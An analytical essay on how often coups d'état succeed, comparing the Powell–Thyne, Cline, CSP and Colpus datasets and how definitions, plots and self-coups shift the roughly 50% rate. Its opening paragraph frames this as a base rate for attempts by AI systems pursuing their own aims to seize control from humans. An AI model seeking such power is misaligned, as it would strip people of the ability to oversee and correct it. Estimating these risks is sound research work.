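# How often coups succeed, and what the figure says about AI seizures of power

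## What counts as a coup, and how the datasets are built

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or officials to remove the head of their own government. Scholars have kept lists of coups for more than half a century, and on the lists that include failures, about half of the attempts since the Second World War failed. That figure may help us judge whether an attempt would also tend to fail if AI systems acting on aims of their own tried to take control from humans, or if a small group used AI systems to take over a state. Nobody has a list of such attempts, and coups are one of the few kinds of power seizure for which a long list exists.

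Reasoning from coups to a new case in this way uses a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a class of past cases, taken as a starting estimate for the next one. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age starts from the share of drivers of that age who crashed last year, and adjusts as more facts come in. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class, and for coups, scholars defined the class. The success rate is the number of successful coups divided by all coup attempts in a dataset, so scholars had to decide which events count as attempts and how long a new ruler must last for an attempt to count as a success.

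### Target, perpetrators and tactics

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of a coup. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois that keeps the largest list of coups, conceded this in *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021). Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and based their own on what they had in common. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Each part of that definition excludes many events.

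Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if it targets the chief executive, which rules out the following three cases. When a handful of Nepalese police rose against their officers over bad food rations, the prime minister was in no danger, so the event was a mutiny. In 1959, military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi, but Frondizi stayed in office. In December 1964, South Vietnamese officers dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, without moving against President Phan Khac Suu.

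The earlier studies disagreed more about who could carry out a coup. Samuel Finer, whose work many later scholars took as their starting point, counted only the armed forces, and six of the other studies had a similarly narrow focus. Morris Janowitz included any organised faction. Powell and Thyne include anyone in the state elite, military or civilian. They count civilians because civilian members of a government often start a coup alone, and the military decides afterwards whether to join. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. Excluding civilian-led coups would affect the success rate, because a dataset limited to military coups would omit Dia's attempt and would tend to include the attempts soldiers joined but omit those they refused to join. The number of cases affected is modest. Eschenauer-Engler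 and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, and found that soldiers led most of them and civilians led a small number.

People outside the state cannot carry out a coup under this definition, however much they contribute to a ruler's fall. This excludes rebellions. When the FMLN guerrillas launched their first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, they urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government helped them. The definition also excludes popular revolts, such as the student protests in South Korea in 1960 that eventually led to President Rhee's resignation, and foreign invasions, such as the one in which Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. An attempt with foreign help can still count. The CIA played a large part in the Iranian coup of 1953, but it counts because Iranians carried it out. Powell and Thyne treat assassinations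 similarly. They count the killing of Faisal II of Iraq in 1958, which was part of a conspiracy within the state, but not the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in 1994, because they place the killers outside the government.

A self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish) occurs when a sitting leader breaks the law to stay in office or take more power. The Powell–Thyne dataset excludes self-coups because a coup must target the incumbent. It excludes two events in the career of the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm for different reasons. He took office in 1962 through a vote of confidence in the assembly, which was legal, and when he later tried to take powers beyond the constitution, he was already the ruler.

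Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if the tactics are illegal and visible. During the mass protests of 2008 in Thailand, General Anupong bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, which they regard as lawful pressure. The visibility requirement excludes coup plots, which are conspiracies exposed or dropped before any overt move. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have acted. Plots and rumours are often too minor for the large news media to report, and governments have a motive to invent them because a plot gives them an excuse to impose emergency rule or arrest rivals. For the same reason, Powell and Thyne exclude coups that surface only as an accusation at a later trial.

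An event does not have to be violent to count as a coup attempt. Most coup attempts are bloodless, and requiring a minimum number of deaths would blur the line between coups and civil wars. Compilers of war data have also had trouble separating the two. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in the armed-conflict dataset of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and four more among the internal wars of the Correlates of War project, that they think are better described as coups.

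### The seven-day rule

Many failed coups are easy to recognise because the government puts them down within hours. Others remove the incumbent and then collapse. The Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 deposed him for three days, and few people would call that a success. To settle such cases, Powell and Thyne use the seven-day rule, under which a coup succeeds if its makers seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The rule goes back to William Thompson's *Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973), which counted a coup as successful if the ruling arrangement set up afterwards lasted a week. Many later compilers adopted this convention.

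Powell and Thyne admit that their one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that a rival test has a better theoretical basis. Under that test, from Rosemary O'Kane's 1987 book, a coup is successful if it led to a government of the conspirators' own choosing. But plotters do not always want to choose a government. In Mauritania in 2005, soldiers ended President Taya's regime, and the coup leaders barred members of the military from running in the elections that followed. That coup is hard to call a success by O'Kane's test, although Taya's opponents in the army had removed him. A compiler can count days without guessing at motives, but to apply O'Kane's test fairly they would need to know what the plotters wanted, and coup leaders nearly always talk of democracy and freedom whatever their real aims.

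Powell and Thyne's codebook (2011) has just two values for the outcome of an attempt, 1 for failure and 2 for success, so a junta that falls on its tenth day gets the same code as one that rules for twenty years. A success rate based on these codes measures how often plotters take power and survive the first week, but not how long they last after that or whether they get what they wanted.

On the project's current web page, Powell and Thyne word the rule slightly differently, saying that the perpetrators "or their agents" must control power for seven days. The added words cover officers who install someone else as leader. The page also shows the rule in use, with a tentative entry added after a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and a promise to record the outcome within one week.

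### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne began their dataset by pooling the events in 14 earlier sources, which gave them 2,141 potential coups between 1950 and 2006. Three of the sources covered only one region, four stopped before 1980, and many entries lacked a day or a month. Three sources (the lists by Arthur Banks, Janowitz and O'Kane) recorded only successful coups, so failed attempts had fewer chances to enter the pool than successful ones.

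Many entries in the pool were duplicates. The authors matched incomplete entries with fuller ones and merged 882 of them, which left 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of these, two or more sources gave the same date and outcome, and the events were easy to confirm from historical documents. The remaining 882 (the same number by coincidence) were doubtful. The authors searched for each in press archives, chiefly the historical *New York Times*, the news digest Keesing's and the Lexis-Nexis database, which gave them access to foreign outlets such as Agence France-Presse, Xinhua and the BBC. They confirmed 73 and rejected 809, for the following reasons.

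| Reason for exclusion | Events |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 |
| No overt move to take power, mostly plots and rumours | 167 |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 |
| Too little detail to match the entry to a particular event | 89 |
| Self-coup | 52 |
| Chief executive not the target | 46 |
| Legal attempt to remove the executive | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt from outside the state or without a wider conspiracy | 25 |
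| Action by a foreign government or mercenaries | 18 |

(The article's text prints 139 for the entries with too little detail, but the total of 809 and the authors' own percentages both require 89.)

According to the article, a last search of major news media up to 2010 found seven cases that none of the earlier sources had, although its list has ten. The final count was 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded.

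Powell and Thyne rejected almost two thirds of the distinct candidates. Most of the rejected events did take place, but earlier scholars had used the word "coup" more broadly. Powell and Thyne call these entries false positives only in relation to their own definition. Broader sources lost a larger share of their events. Thompson's list of coups by regular armed forces lost 45 of 215, while a list for the Americas by Erika Moreno and colleagues lost 107 of 218. More than two fifths of those 107 were fights with rebels.

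The dataset's observations are rarely original, as its authors say. At least two earlier scholars already agreed on the date and outcome of 377 of the 450 attempts that came out of the pool. The authors added a single definition, applied to every case, and a press source that anyone can look up.

### What the archives may have missed

Of the 171 events without evidence, a few look like data-entry errors, with the wrong country or year. Others may be real coups known to a scholar who read the local language or had worked in the country. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, had long foreign-policy experience, and about a quarter of the events dropped from his list are among the 171. Since 77% of the sources listed in the Powell–Thyne dataset are *New York Times* reports, the dataset probably has gaps in the early years and in countries where Western newspapers had few reporters.

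Powell and Thyne used the unverifiable events to test for such gaps. For each region and each year, they divided the number of coups for which they found no evidence by the number that earlier scholars had coded. If the Western press had overlooked a region, its share of unverifiable events should be high. The shares were highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences were small enough to be chance (χ² = 4.27, p = 0.37). The correlation between year and unverifiable share was weak and also not significant (r = −0.15, p = 0.25). The 2000s had the lowest share, as expected, but the 1950s had the next lowest, even though the gap should have been widest in that decade.

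This is partly reassuring, but such a test can only find events that an earlier scholar recorded. An unrecorded barracks revolt is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. In a comparison of five regions, a difference may also be real even if it isn't statistically significant.

Failed coups may also be less likely to be recorded than successful ones. This gap matters more for a success rate, and a comparison by region and year cannot reveal it. A change of president makes the news everywhere, but an attempt that loyal troops put down within hours may not. In *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) say they are confident that their list of successful coups is comprehensive, call their coverage of failed attempts good, and trust their coverage of plots least.

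The growth of the Cline dataset also suggests that coup datasets are more likely to be missing failures than successes, which would make coups look somewhat more successful than they were. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) reports that the dataset held 975 events in December 2022, of which 441 were successful coups. By February 2026 it held 1,161, and only 31 of the net addition of 186 were successes. Part of that growth comes from the Center's wider definition, so it is not a clean measure of what other datasets missed.

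### Four datasets side by side

Three other datasets recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in the rules described above. The Cline Center's is the broadest. It covers organised efforts to remove a national executive by irregular means, as well as efforts to displace the authority of another branch of government. The perpetrators may come from inside or outside the state, and self-coups qualify. It counts a coup as successful once the perpetrators have seized or removed the target's authority. After nearly two years of collecting evidence, the Cline Center classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup by the president and an attempted coup by dissidents. The Powell–Thyne rules exclude both categories. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page gives current totals of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

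The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, keeps the CSP dataset, which covers countries of more than 500,000 people. Its compilers, Marshall and Marshall, define a coup as a forceful seizure of executive power by a faction within the country's ruling or political elite. For a coup to count as successful, the new executive must exercise effective authority for a month, compared with a week in Powell and Thyne's dataset, so a coup whose leader rules for ten days is a success only in theirs. Marshall and Marshall put invasions, rebel victories, self-coups and resignations under pressure on separate lists. Hosni Mubarak's departure in Egypt in February 2011 is on the list of resignations, although he handed power to the armed forces. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* has a version of the dataset that runs to 2021.

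Colpus is the newest of the four datasets. Chin, Carter and Wright, who describe it in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), built it because no global dataset recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. They separate coups that replace the leader but preserve the ruling coalition from regime-change coups, which change the coalition. Researchers had long linked poverty with coups, but in the Colpus data poverty predicts only regime-change coups.

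| Dataset | Compiler | Period | Who may be a perpetrator | Outcomes coded | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell–Thyne | Powell and Thyne | 1950 to the present | Soldiers and civilian elites inside the state | Successful (seven days), failed | Entry for Niger added 29 August 2026 |
| Cline | Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | People inside or outside the government, including the sitting leader | Successful, failed, conspiracy | 2.2.2, 17 February 2026 |
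| CSP | Center for Systemic Peace | 1946 to 2021 | Factions within the ruling or political elite | Successful (one month), failed, plotted, alleged | List to 2021 |
| Colpus | Chin and colleagues | 1946 onwards | Recorded case by case, with the makers' tie to the regime | Successful and failed, sorted by type of coup | Published December 2021 |

The Powell–Thyne entry in this table may soon be out of date. In their note of 29 August 2026 about Niger, Powell and Thyne also announced that larger updates "in the coming weeks" would lead to "substantial revisions", and that they would archive the earlier versions. Their page still carries the note and lists no such revision. It is unclear whether the changes will affect the definition, the older cases or the outcomes. Published results based on the dataset use versions that predate these changes.

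The four datasets are not independent counts. The CSP list was one of the 14 sources Powell and Thyne drew on, and in 2011 Marshall and Marshall checked the CSP list against Powell and Thyne's dataset and added cases from it. According to its version history, the Cline Center dataset started from CSP and several older lists, then took in events from Powell and Thyne. It added 66 events in 2025 that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and another 47 in 2026 after a review of Colpus. A failed coup missed by the scholars and newspapers behind the first lists may well be missing from the later ones too, so agreement among the datasets is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate searches would be.

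## The view that about half of coups fail

On the simplest reading of the historical record, about half of coup attempts succeed. Someone who knew only that soldiers had surrounded a presidential palace should put the soldiers' chance of success near 50%. The best argument for this reading is that scholars who define coups differently have still found similar success rates.

Powell and Thyne count 227 successes in 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, a success rate of 49.7%. By October 2023 their dataset had grown to 492 attempts, of which 245 succeeded (49.8%), according to Voice of America's data feature *By The Numbers*. The Cline Center uses a broader definition and lists nearly 400 more attempts, but its success rate is similar. Excluding conspiracies, it counts 472 successes and 408 failures, a rate of 53.6%.

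The two lists share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The CSP dataset gives a lower success rate, about 41%. *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* (DeSilver 2017), a short Pew Research Center report, used it to count 225 successful coups and 328 failed ones since the Second World War.

| Dataset and period | Successful | Failed | Success rate |
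|---|---|---|---|
| Powell–Thyne, 1950 to 2010 | 227 | 230 | 49.7% |
| Powell–Thyne, 1950 to October 2023 | 245 | 247 | 49.8% |
| Cline, 1945 to early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 53.6% |
| CSP, 1946 to November 2017 | 225 | 328 | 40.7% |

The Center for Systemic Peace's one-month threshold must lower its success rate a little, but most of the gap comes from its higher count of failures. Its list has 81 more failures and 20 fewer successes than the 2023 version of the Powell–Thyne dataset, even though it ends almost six years earlier. Based on these four rows, any success rate from about 40% to about 55% is defensible.

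Powell and Thyne also report a mean success rate of 48% in the same article as the 49.7%, without explaining the difference. The 48% accompanies a chart of yearly success rates, so it is probably the average of those rates, which gives each year equal weight regardless of how many attempts it had. If six of ten attempts succeeded in one year and neither of two succeeded in the next, the pooled rate would be 50% (six of 12), but the average of the yearly rates (60% and 0%) would be 30%. A mean slightly below the pooled rate would suggest that plotters did a little worse in years with few attempts. The pooled 49.7% is the better figure for judging a single attempt because it counts every attempt once.

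### Highs and lows since 1950

About half of coup attempts succeeded overall, but Powell and Thyne found that the success rate varied widely over time. It peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then declined until the turn of the century. It jumped in 2003, and 12 of the 18 attempts between then and 2010 succeeded (67%), compared with 215 of 439 (49%) before 2003.

A few years later, DeSilver found the opposite trend in the CSP dataset. Well over half of attempts succeeded between 1946 and 1969, but only a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and November 2017 did. He counted Zimbabwe's coup as a success, although its outcome was still uncertain at the time.

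So the rate was 67% in one period and 25% in the next, which looks like a collapse. Whether it was one depends on how much 18 or 24 attempts can reveal. A confidence interval gives a rough answer. It treats each attempt as a draw with some fixed underlying chance of success, and it gives the range of chances that fit the observed count reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works for small samples. If *s* of *n* attempts succeeded and *f* failed, the 95% interval has its centre at

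(*s* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)

and extends on each side by

1.96 × √(*s* × *f* / *n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84).

For 12 successes in 18 attempts, the centre of the interval is 13.92 / 21.84, or 0.637. The term under the square root is 12 × 6 / 18 + 0.96 = 4.96, so the interval extends by 1.96 × 2.227 / 21.84, or 0.200, on each side. The underlying chance of success could therefore have been between about 44% and 84%, which includes an unchanged rate of 49%. Powell and Thyne also picked 2003 as the starting point after seeing the rise, which makes a chance run of successes look more meaningful than it is.

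For six successes in 24 attempts, the same steps give a range from about 12% to about 45%. The whole range is below half, so under the CSP rules, plotters in the 2010s probably faced worse than even odds. The success rate over the whole CSP period was also below half, at 41%. That rate lies inside the range, so the 24 attempts alone can't establish that the odds had changed.

The two periods also come from different datasets, which disagree about what counts as a successful coup. DeSilver's 24 attempts include six successful coups worldwide. VOA's list of deposed leaders, based largely on Powell and Thyne, has seven in Africa alone between 2010 and 2017. One is Hosni Mubarak, whose departure in 2011 the Center for Systemic Peace classifies as a resignation. Another is Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who fell in October 2014. DeSilver names Thailand's coup of May 2014 as the last before Zimbabwe's,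 so the Center cannot have listed Compaoré's fall as a successful coup. Two or three such decisions can move a decade's success rate by ten points.

The early part of the CSP record is harder to dismiss. If well over half of attempts succeeded before 1970 and only 41% succeeded overall, the rate after 1970 must have been below 41%. This decline appears within a single dataset that covers far more than 24 attempts. But some of it may come from gaps in the early archives, since missing failures would make the early success rate look too high. DeSilver gives no counts for the early period, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

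### Africa, decade by decade

VOA's feature includes a table of success rates by decade. The rows add up to 220 attempts, which is VOA's total for Africa, although the text around the table describes coups "around the world". Africa is still the best place to look for a trend because it has had more attempts than any other region. The last column below adds the Wilson interval for each decade.

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful | Success rate | 95% interval |
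|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 61% | 46–74% |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 43% | 29–58% |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 56% | 41–71% |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 41% | 27–57% |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 36% | 20–57% |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 47% | 26–69% |
| 2020–October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 39–84% |

The rates range from 36% to 64%, but every interval includes 50%. If the chance of success had never changed, differences at least this large would still occur more than a third of the time (chi-squared test, χ² = 7.55, seven degrees of freedom, p = 0.37).

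News organisations have nevertheless inferred opposite trends in the success rate from the record. GZERO Media (2023) reported in July that coups worldwide had become less common and less successful. A few months later, VOA reported that coups were becoming less frequent but that their success rate had been far higher in the past decade than before. VOA's claim rests mostly on the nine successes in 14 attempts after 2019. From 2010 to 2019, the African success rate was 47%, lower than in the 1960s or the 1980s.

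Moderate changes in the success rate are nearly undetectable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 385 attempts from before the change and 385 from after it. The whole Powell–Thyne dataset has fewer than 500. At the recent pace of about three attempts a year, the second sample would take more than a century to collect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% would take only about 55 attempts from each period.

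The true intervals are even wider than those in the table, because the calculations treat attempts as independent. Jonathan Powell told VOA that a recent coup can change the balance of power inside an army and provoke counter-coups, so that some countries fall into a "coup trap". Mali, for example, had no attempts for 20 years and then four in about a decade. When attempts cluster like this, 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

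### The count since 2020

A real change in the success rate is most likely to appear in the recent wave of coups. Powell's own list for Africa from 2021 to 2023 has eight successes and five failures, according to Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025). VOA counts nine successes on the continent from 2020 to October 2023 because it includes Mali's coup of August 2020. ADF Magazine reports a failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024, followed in 2025 by successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed attempt in Benin. In the latest case, an uprising in Niger on 29 August 2026, loyal forces regained control of the capital within hours, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

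| Year | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali | |
| 2021 | Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan | Niger, Sudan |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January), Burkina Faso (September) | Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 2023 | Niger, Gabon | Sudan |
| 2024 | | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2025 | Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau | Benin |
| 2026 | | Niger |

That makes 11 successes in 19 African attempts, or 58%, with an interval from 36% to 77%. Adding the successful 2021 coup in Myanmar, which VOA also mentions, gives 12 of 20. The African figure is more reliable, because a worldwide list compiled from news reports would probably miss some failures.

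A few borderline cases could change the result. An AFP list published by Modern Ghana has ten successful African coups over the same years, up to the end of 2025. It leaves out Chad, where Mahamat Idriss Déby took power in 2021, but Powell includes it. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* mentions a reported coup attempt in Mali in August 2025, after which the junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel, and a plot that the authorities in Burkina Faso uncovered in January 2026. Neither is in the table, because the article describes arrests and accusations but no open move against the ruler. Dropping Chad and counting both of these as failed attempts would give ten successes in 20 attempts, exactly half.

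The sources agree fairly closely on the number of failures. In March 2026, Noon Post counted at least ten successful coups and seven failed ones since 2020. The table also lists seven failures before Niger's in August. Powell and Thyne's planned revisions may still change some of these entries.

The wave since 2020 therefore shows that African soldiers have been attempting coups more often, but it is only weak evidence that each attempt has become more likely to succeed.

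### Regions and countries

The success rate differs little between regions. In Powell and Thyne's article, it ranged from 33% in Europe to 56% in Asia, with the Middle East at 46%, the Americas at 48% and Africa at 52%. Europe had only 12 attempts, four of which succeeded. A chi-squared test across the five regions gives χ² = 2.96 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.56), so chance alone would often produce differences at least this large.

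The European rate was not stable. VOA's later figures show eight successes in 17 attempts in Europe by 2023, or 47%, about the same as Latin America and the Middle East. Some of that change may come from regrouping. VOA has only 44 attempts in the Middle East, compared with 72 in the earlier article, so some countries must have moved to another region. In the newer table, South Asia has the highest rate, 63%, from ten successes in 16 attempts. The two regions with more than 100 attempts, Africa and Latin America, are at 50% and 48%.

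Success rates vary much more between individual countries. In Burkina Faso, nine of ten attempts succeeded, and the only failure was in 2015. Six of 18 attempts succeeded in Sudan, six of eight in Nigeria, two of seven in Chad, and none of three in Zambia. Outside Africa, *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which documents a 2015 copy of their dataset, lists 20 attempts in Argentina. DeSilver's count from the CSP dataset includes seven successful coups there, so roughly a third of Argentine attempts succeeded, if the two sources can be combined.

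The differences between these countries' records could be due to chance. Fifteen African countries have had seven or more coup attempts. If all 15 had the same underlying chance of success, their success rates would differ at least as much as they actually do about a quarter of the time (χ² = 17.4, 14 degrees of freedom, p = 0.24). Features such as a weak presidential guard in Burkina Faso or a divided army in Sudan may still explain the records, but the records alone don't show that they do. The test is weak because each country has had so few attempts, so it could easily miss real differences. Still, a forecaster who replaced the general rate with Burkina Faso's 90% would be relying heavily on ten events.

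### Fewer attempts

The number of coup attempts has changed far more clearly than their success rate. Powell and Thyne found that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, as many in each year as in the whole period from 2003 to 2010.

Coup attempts declined most in Latin America. Powell and Thyne counted 145 attempts in the Americas up to 2010, and in 2023 VOA put the total for Latin America at 146. At the start of 2019, Axios' *Coups are becoming a thing of the past* noted that the region had not had an attempt in nearly a decade. In Africa the number fell from 42 in the 1970s to 17 in the 2010s, before the recent wave brought 14 in less than four years. GZERO Media attributes part of the worldwide decline to the end of the Cold War, after which the superpowers had less interest in backing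 coups against governments they disliked. Powell told VOA that coups are increasingly limited to the poorest countries.

People who say that coups "work less often than they used to" can easily confuse a fall in the number of attempts with a fall in the success rate. Africa had 25 successful coups in the 1960s and eight in the 2010s, a drop of 17. If the success rate had stayed at its 1960s level of 61%, the 17 attempts of the 2010s would have produced about ten successes instead of eight. Fewer attempts therefore account for about 15 of the 17 fewer successes, and the lower success rate for about two. An African president in the 2010s was much safer than one in the 1960s because soldiers tried to remove him less often. When they did try, his chances of survival were only slightly better, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

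## The view that the figure depends on what is counted

A success rate can stay near one half for seventy years simply because scholars kept using similar rules for what to count. Someone who accepts every entry in the datasets can still object that the figure depends partly on those rules, and that other reasonable rules would give a different one. This objection is easy to test because the success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Changing which events are included changes the number of attempts and often the number of successes, while changing what a success must achieve changes only the number of successes.

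### Plots

The Cline Center's success rate of 53.6% leaves out the 281 conspiracies in its dataset. None of them put anyone in power, so counting them as failures lowers the rate to 40.7% (472 successes in 1,161 events).

There is a good argument for counting plots. A colonel arrested the night before his coup has failed as completely as one arrested at the palace gate, so a dataset without plots overstates how often people who start planning a coup end up in office.

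Governments may have invented some of these plots, though, which is one reason Powell and Thyne leave plots out. An invented plot shouldn't count as a failure, since nobody attempted anything. If governments had invented half of the 281, the success rate would be about 46%. The data may also miss real plots, because conspirators who lose their nerve may leave no record, and counting those plots would lower the rate. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the true figure could be above or below 40.7%.

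The number of recorded plots also depends on how hard scholars look for them. The Cline Center's totals from February 2024 and February 2026 show how much it can grow.

| Cline version | Successful | Failed | Conspiracies | Success rate without plots | Success rate with plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 443 | 352 | 205 | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| February 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 53.6% | 40.7% |

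In two years the Cline Center's count of successful coups grew by 7%, its count of failed attempts by 16% and its count of conspiracies by 37%. Few of these additions can be recent coups. According to the center's version history, 113 of the 161 additions came from its review of other scholars' lists.

Whether an event counts as a plot or an attempt is also a matter of judgement. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Sharan Grewal, Journal of Democracy, 2024) includes Brazil in 2022 among the power grabs by sitting presidents that failed because the military refused to help. The Cline Center first coded an event in Brazil that December as a failed attempt, then reclassified it as a conspiracy. If both sources mean the same episode, the reclassification removed a failure from the success rate even though the event itself had not changed.

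### Failures that nobody could confirm

Powell and Thyne found no evidence for 171 of the events on earlier scholars' lists. If all 171 were real coup attempts that failed, the success rate would be 227 / (457 + 171), or 36%. Adding the 167 events that lacked an overt move would lower it to 227 / 795, or 29%.

Both figures rest on extreme assumptions. Some of the 171 are probably data-entry errors. Powell and Thyne's percentages imply that between 8 and 15 of them come from the lists by Banks, Janowitz and O'Kane, which include only successful coups (the range allows for overlap between the lists). A successful coup changes the head of government, which is easy to check, so a reported success that nobody can confirm most likely never happened.

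Even the real events among the 171 might not have been coup attempts. Powell and Thyne could establish the facts of 999 other candidates, and only 450 of those (45%) met their definition. A more reasonable pessimistic estimate would assume that all 171 events happened, that the same share met the definition (about 77), and that all of those attempts failed. The success rate would then be 42.5%.

Most of the 167 events without an overt move were plots and rumours, so a rate that includes them doesn't measure how often coup attempts succeed. Some may also have been invented, as may some of the Cline Center's conspiracies.

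These calculations cover only events that an earlier scholar had listed. Attempts that nobody listed could lower the rate further, so 29% is not strictly a lower limit. If the archives are missing no successes, a true success rate of *r* would mean they are missing 227 / *r* − 457 failures.

| True success rate | Missing failures | Share of all failures missing |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 47 | 17% |
| 40% | 110 | 32% |
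| 25% | 451 | 66% |

Western newspapers quite plausibly missed one failed coup in six, especially in the 1950s. But for the true success rate to be 25%, the newspapers and 14 earlier scholars would have to have missed two in three failed coups.

The growth of the Cline dataset gives some idea of the likely correction. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the Center added a net 85 open attempts, of which 29 (34%) succeeded. This lowered the dataset's success rate by only two percentage points. The Center drew most of its additions from existing lists, so a search of local-language archives might find more attempts.

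### Self-coups

Adding plots or unrecorded failures lowers the success rate, but adding self-coups, which Powell and Thyne exclude, raises it, because most self-coups succeed. In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Zhu (2024) counted 83 attempts by leaders between 1945 and 2023 to stay in office beyond their original term, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped compile the Colpus dataset, wrote in Asia Times that they had recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups.

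The two lists use quite different definitions. Zhu counts only leaders who prolong their time in office, and includes those who use legal means. In 37 of the 83 cases, the leader tried to change the rules so that he could run again. Zhu dates the self-coup of Peru's President Fujimori to 1993, when a new constitution allowed him a second term, rather than to 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the old constitution. Chin and Wright require an illegal act but not a longer term. They leave out Evo Morales's extension of term limits in Bolivia in 2017 because the courts approved it.

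Zhu's high rate might come from the legal cases, in which the leader risks less. The thesis has a breakdown by method that makes a rough check possible. Leaders interfered directly with an election, by delaying it, cancelling it, rigging it or refusing to accept the result, in 12 cases and succeeded in eight. That is 67%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 86%. The rate is lower than for the whole list, but 12 cases cannot show whether the difference is real. (The thesis is also inconsistent about leaders who refused to accept defeat. Its table has no successes in three attempts, and its text has one in four.)

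Zhu attributes the high success rate to the fact that the leader already controls much of the state and can move slowly while he wins over the courts, the legislature and the security services. The rate may also look high because failures are hard to see. A president who sounds out his party about a third term and then drops the idea will seldom appear on a list of failed self-coups.

Adding Zhu's cases to the Powell–Thyne totals for October 2023 raises the success rate by about four points, to 53.7% (309 of 575 attempts). Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, compiled a longer list of self-coups, drawing on eight international datasets and verifying 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. If 80% of those succeeded, adding them would raise the Powell–Thyne rate to about 57%. The Cline dataset already contains self-coups, which may partly explain why its rate is slightly higher than Powell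 and Thyne's.

A combined rate would be hard to interpret, though, because a general who succeeds in an ordinary coup gains an office, while a president who succeeds in a self-coup keeps the one he has. The same crisis can also produce both kinds of attempt. Haiti's President Dumarsais Estimé attempted a self-coup in 1950 and lost his office to a coup that May, so a combined list would count one struggle as both a failure and a success.

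Whether South Korea's 2024 martial law declaration is counted depends on the definition used. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December and sent troops to the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Just after 1:00 am the Assembly voted unanimously to demand its repeal, and at about 4:30 am Yoon announced that he would comply, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The Constitutional Court confirmed his impeachment the following April. Chin and Wright count this as a failed self-coup, and GIGA (2025), a German research institute, also calls it one. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes it because Yoon was the chief executive, and Zhu's excludes it because he was trying to overpower parliament rather than prolong his term.

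The political scientist Aurel Croissant, in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), compares Yoon's decree with the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He argues that in both cases a leader or his supporters tried to stop another branch of government from carrying out its constitutional duties. The Cline Center and Chin and Wright both list a failed self-coup by Donald Trump. The Center's entry is for the Capitol attack itself, while Chin and Wright base theirs on his pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence. Zhu bases the self-coup label on Trump's refusal to accept the election result. Counting the event as a failed coup matters a great deal for how people describe it, but would lower the Powell–Thyne success rate by only a tenth of a point.

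### How long a success must last

If removing the incumbent for any length of time counted as success, the three-day Soviet coup of August 1991 would qualify, and the Powell–Thyne success rate up to 2010 would rise from 49.7% to 49.9%. Reaching 55% would take about 24 such cases.

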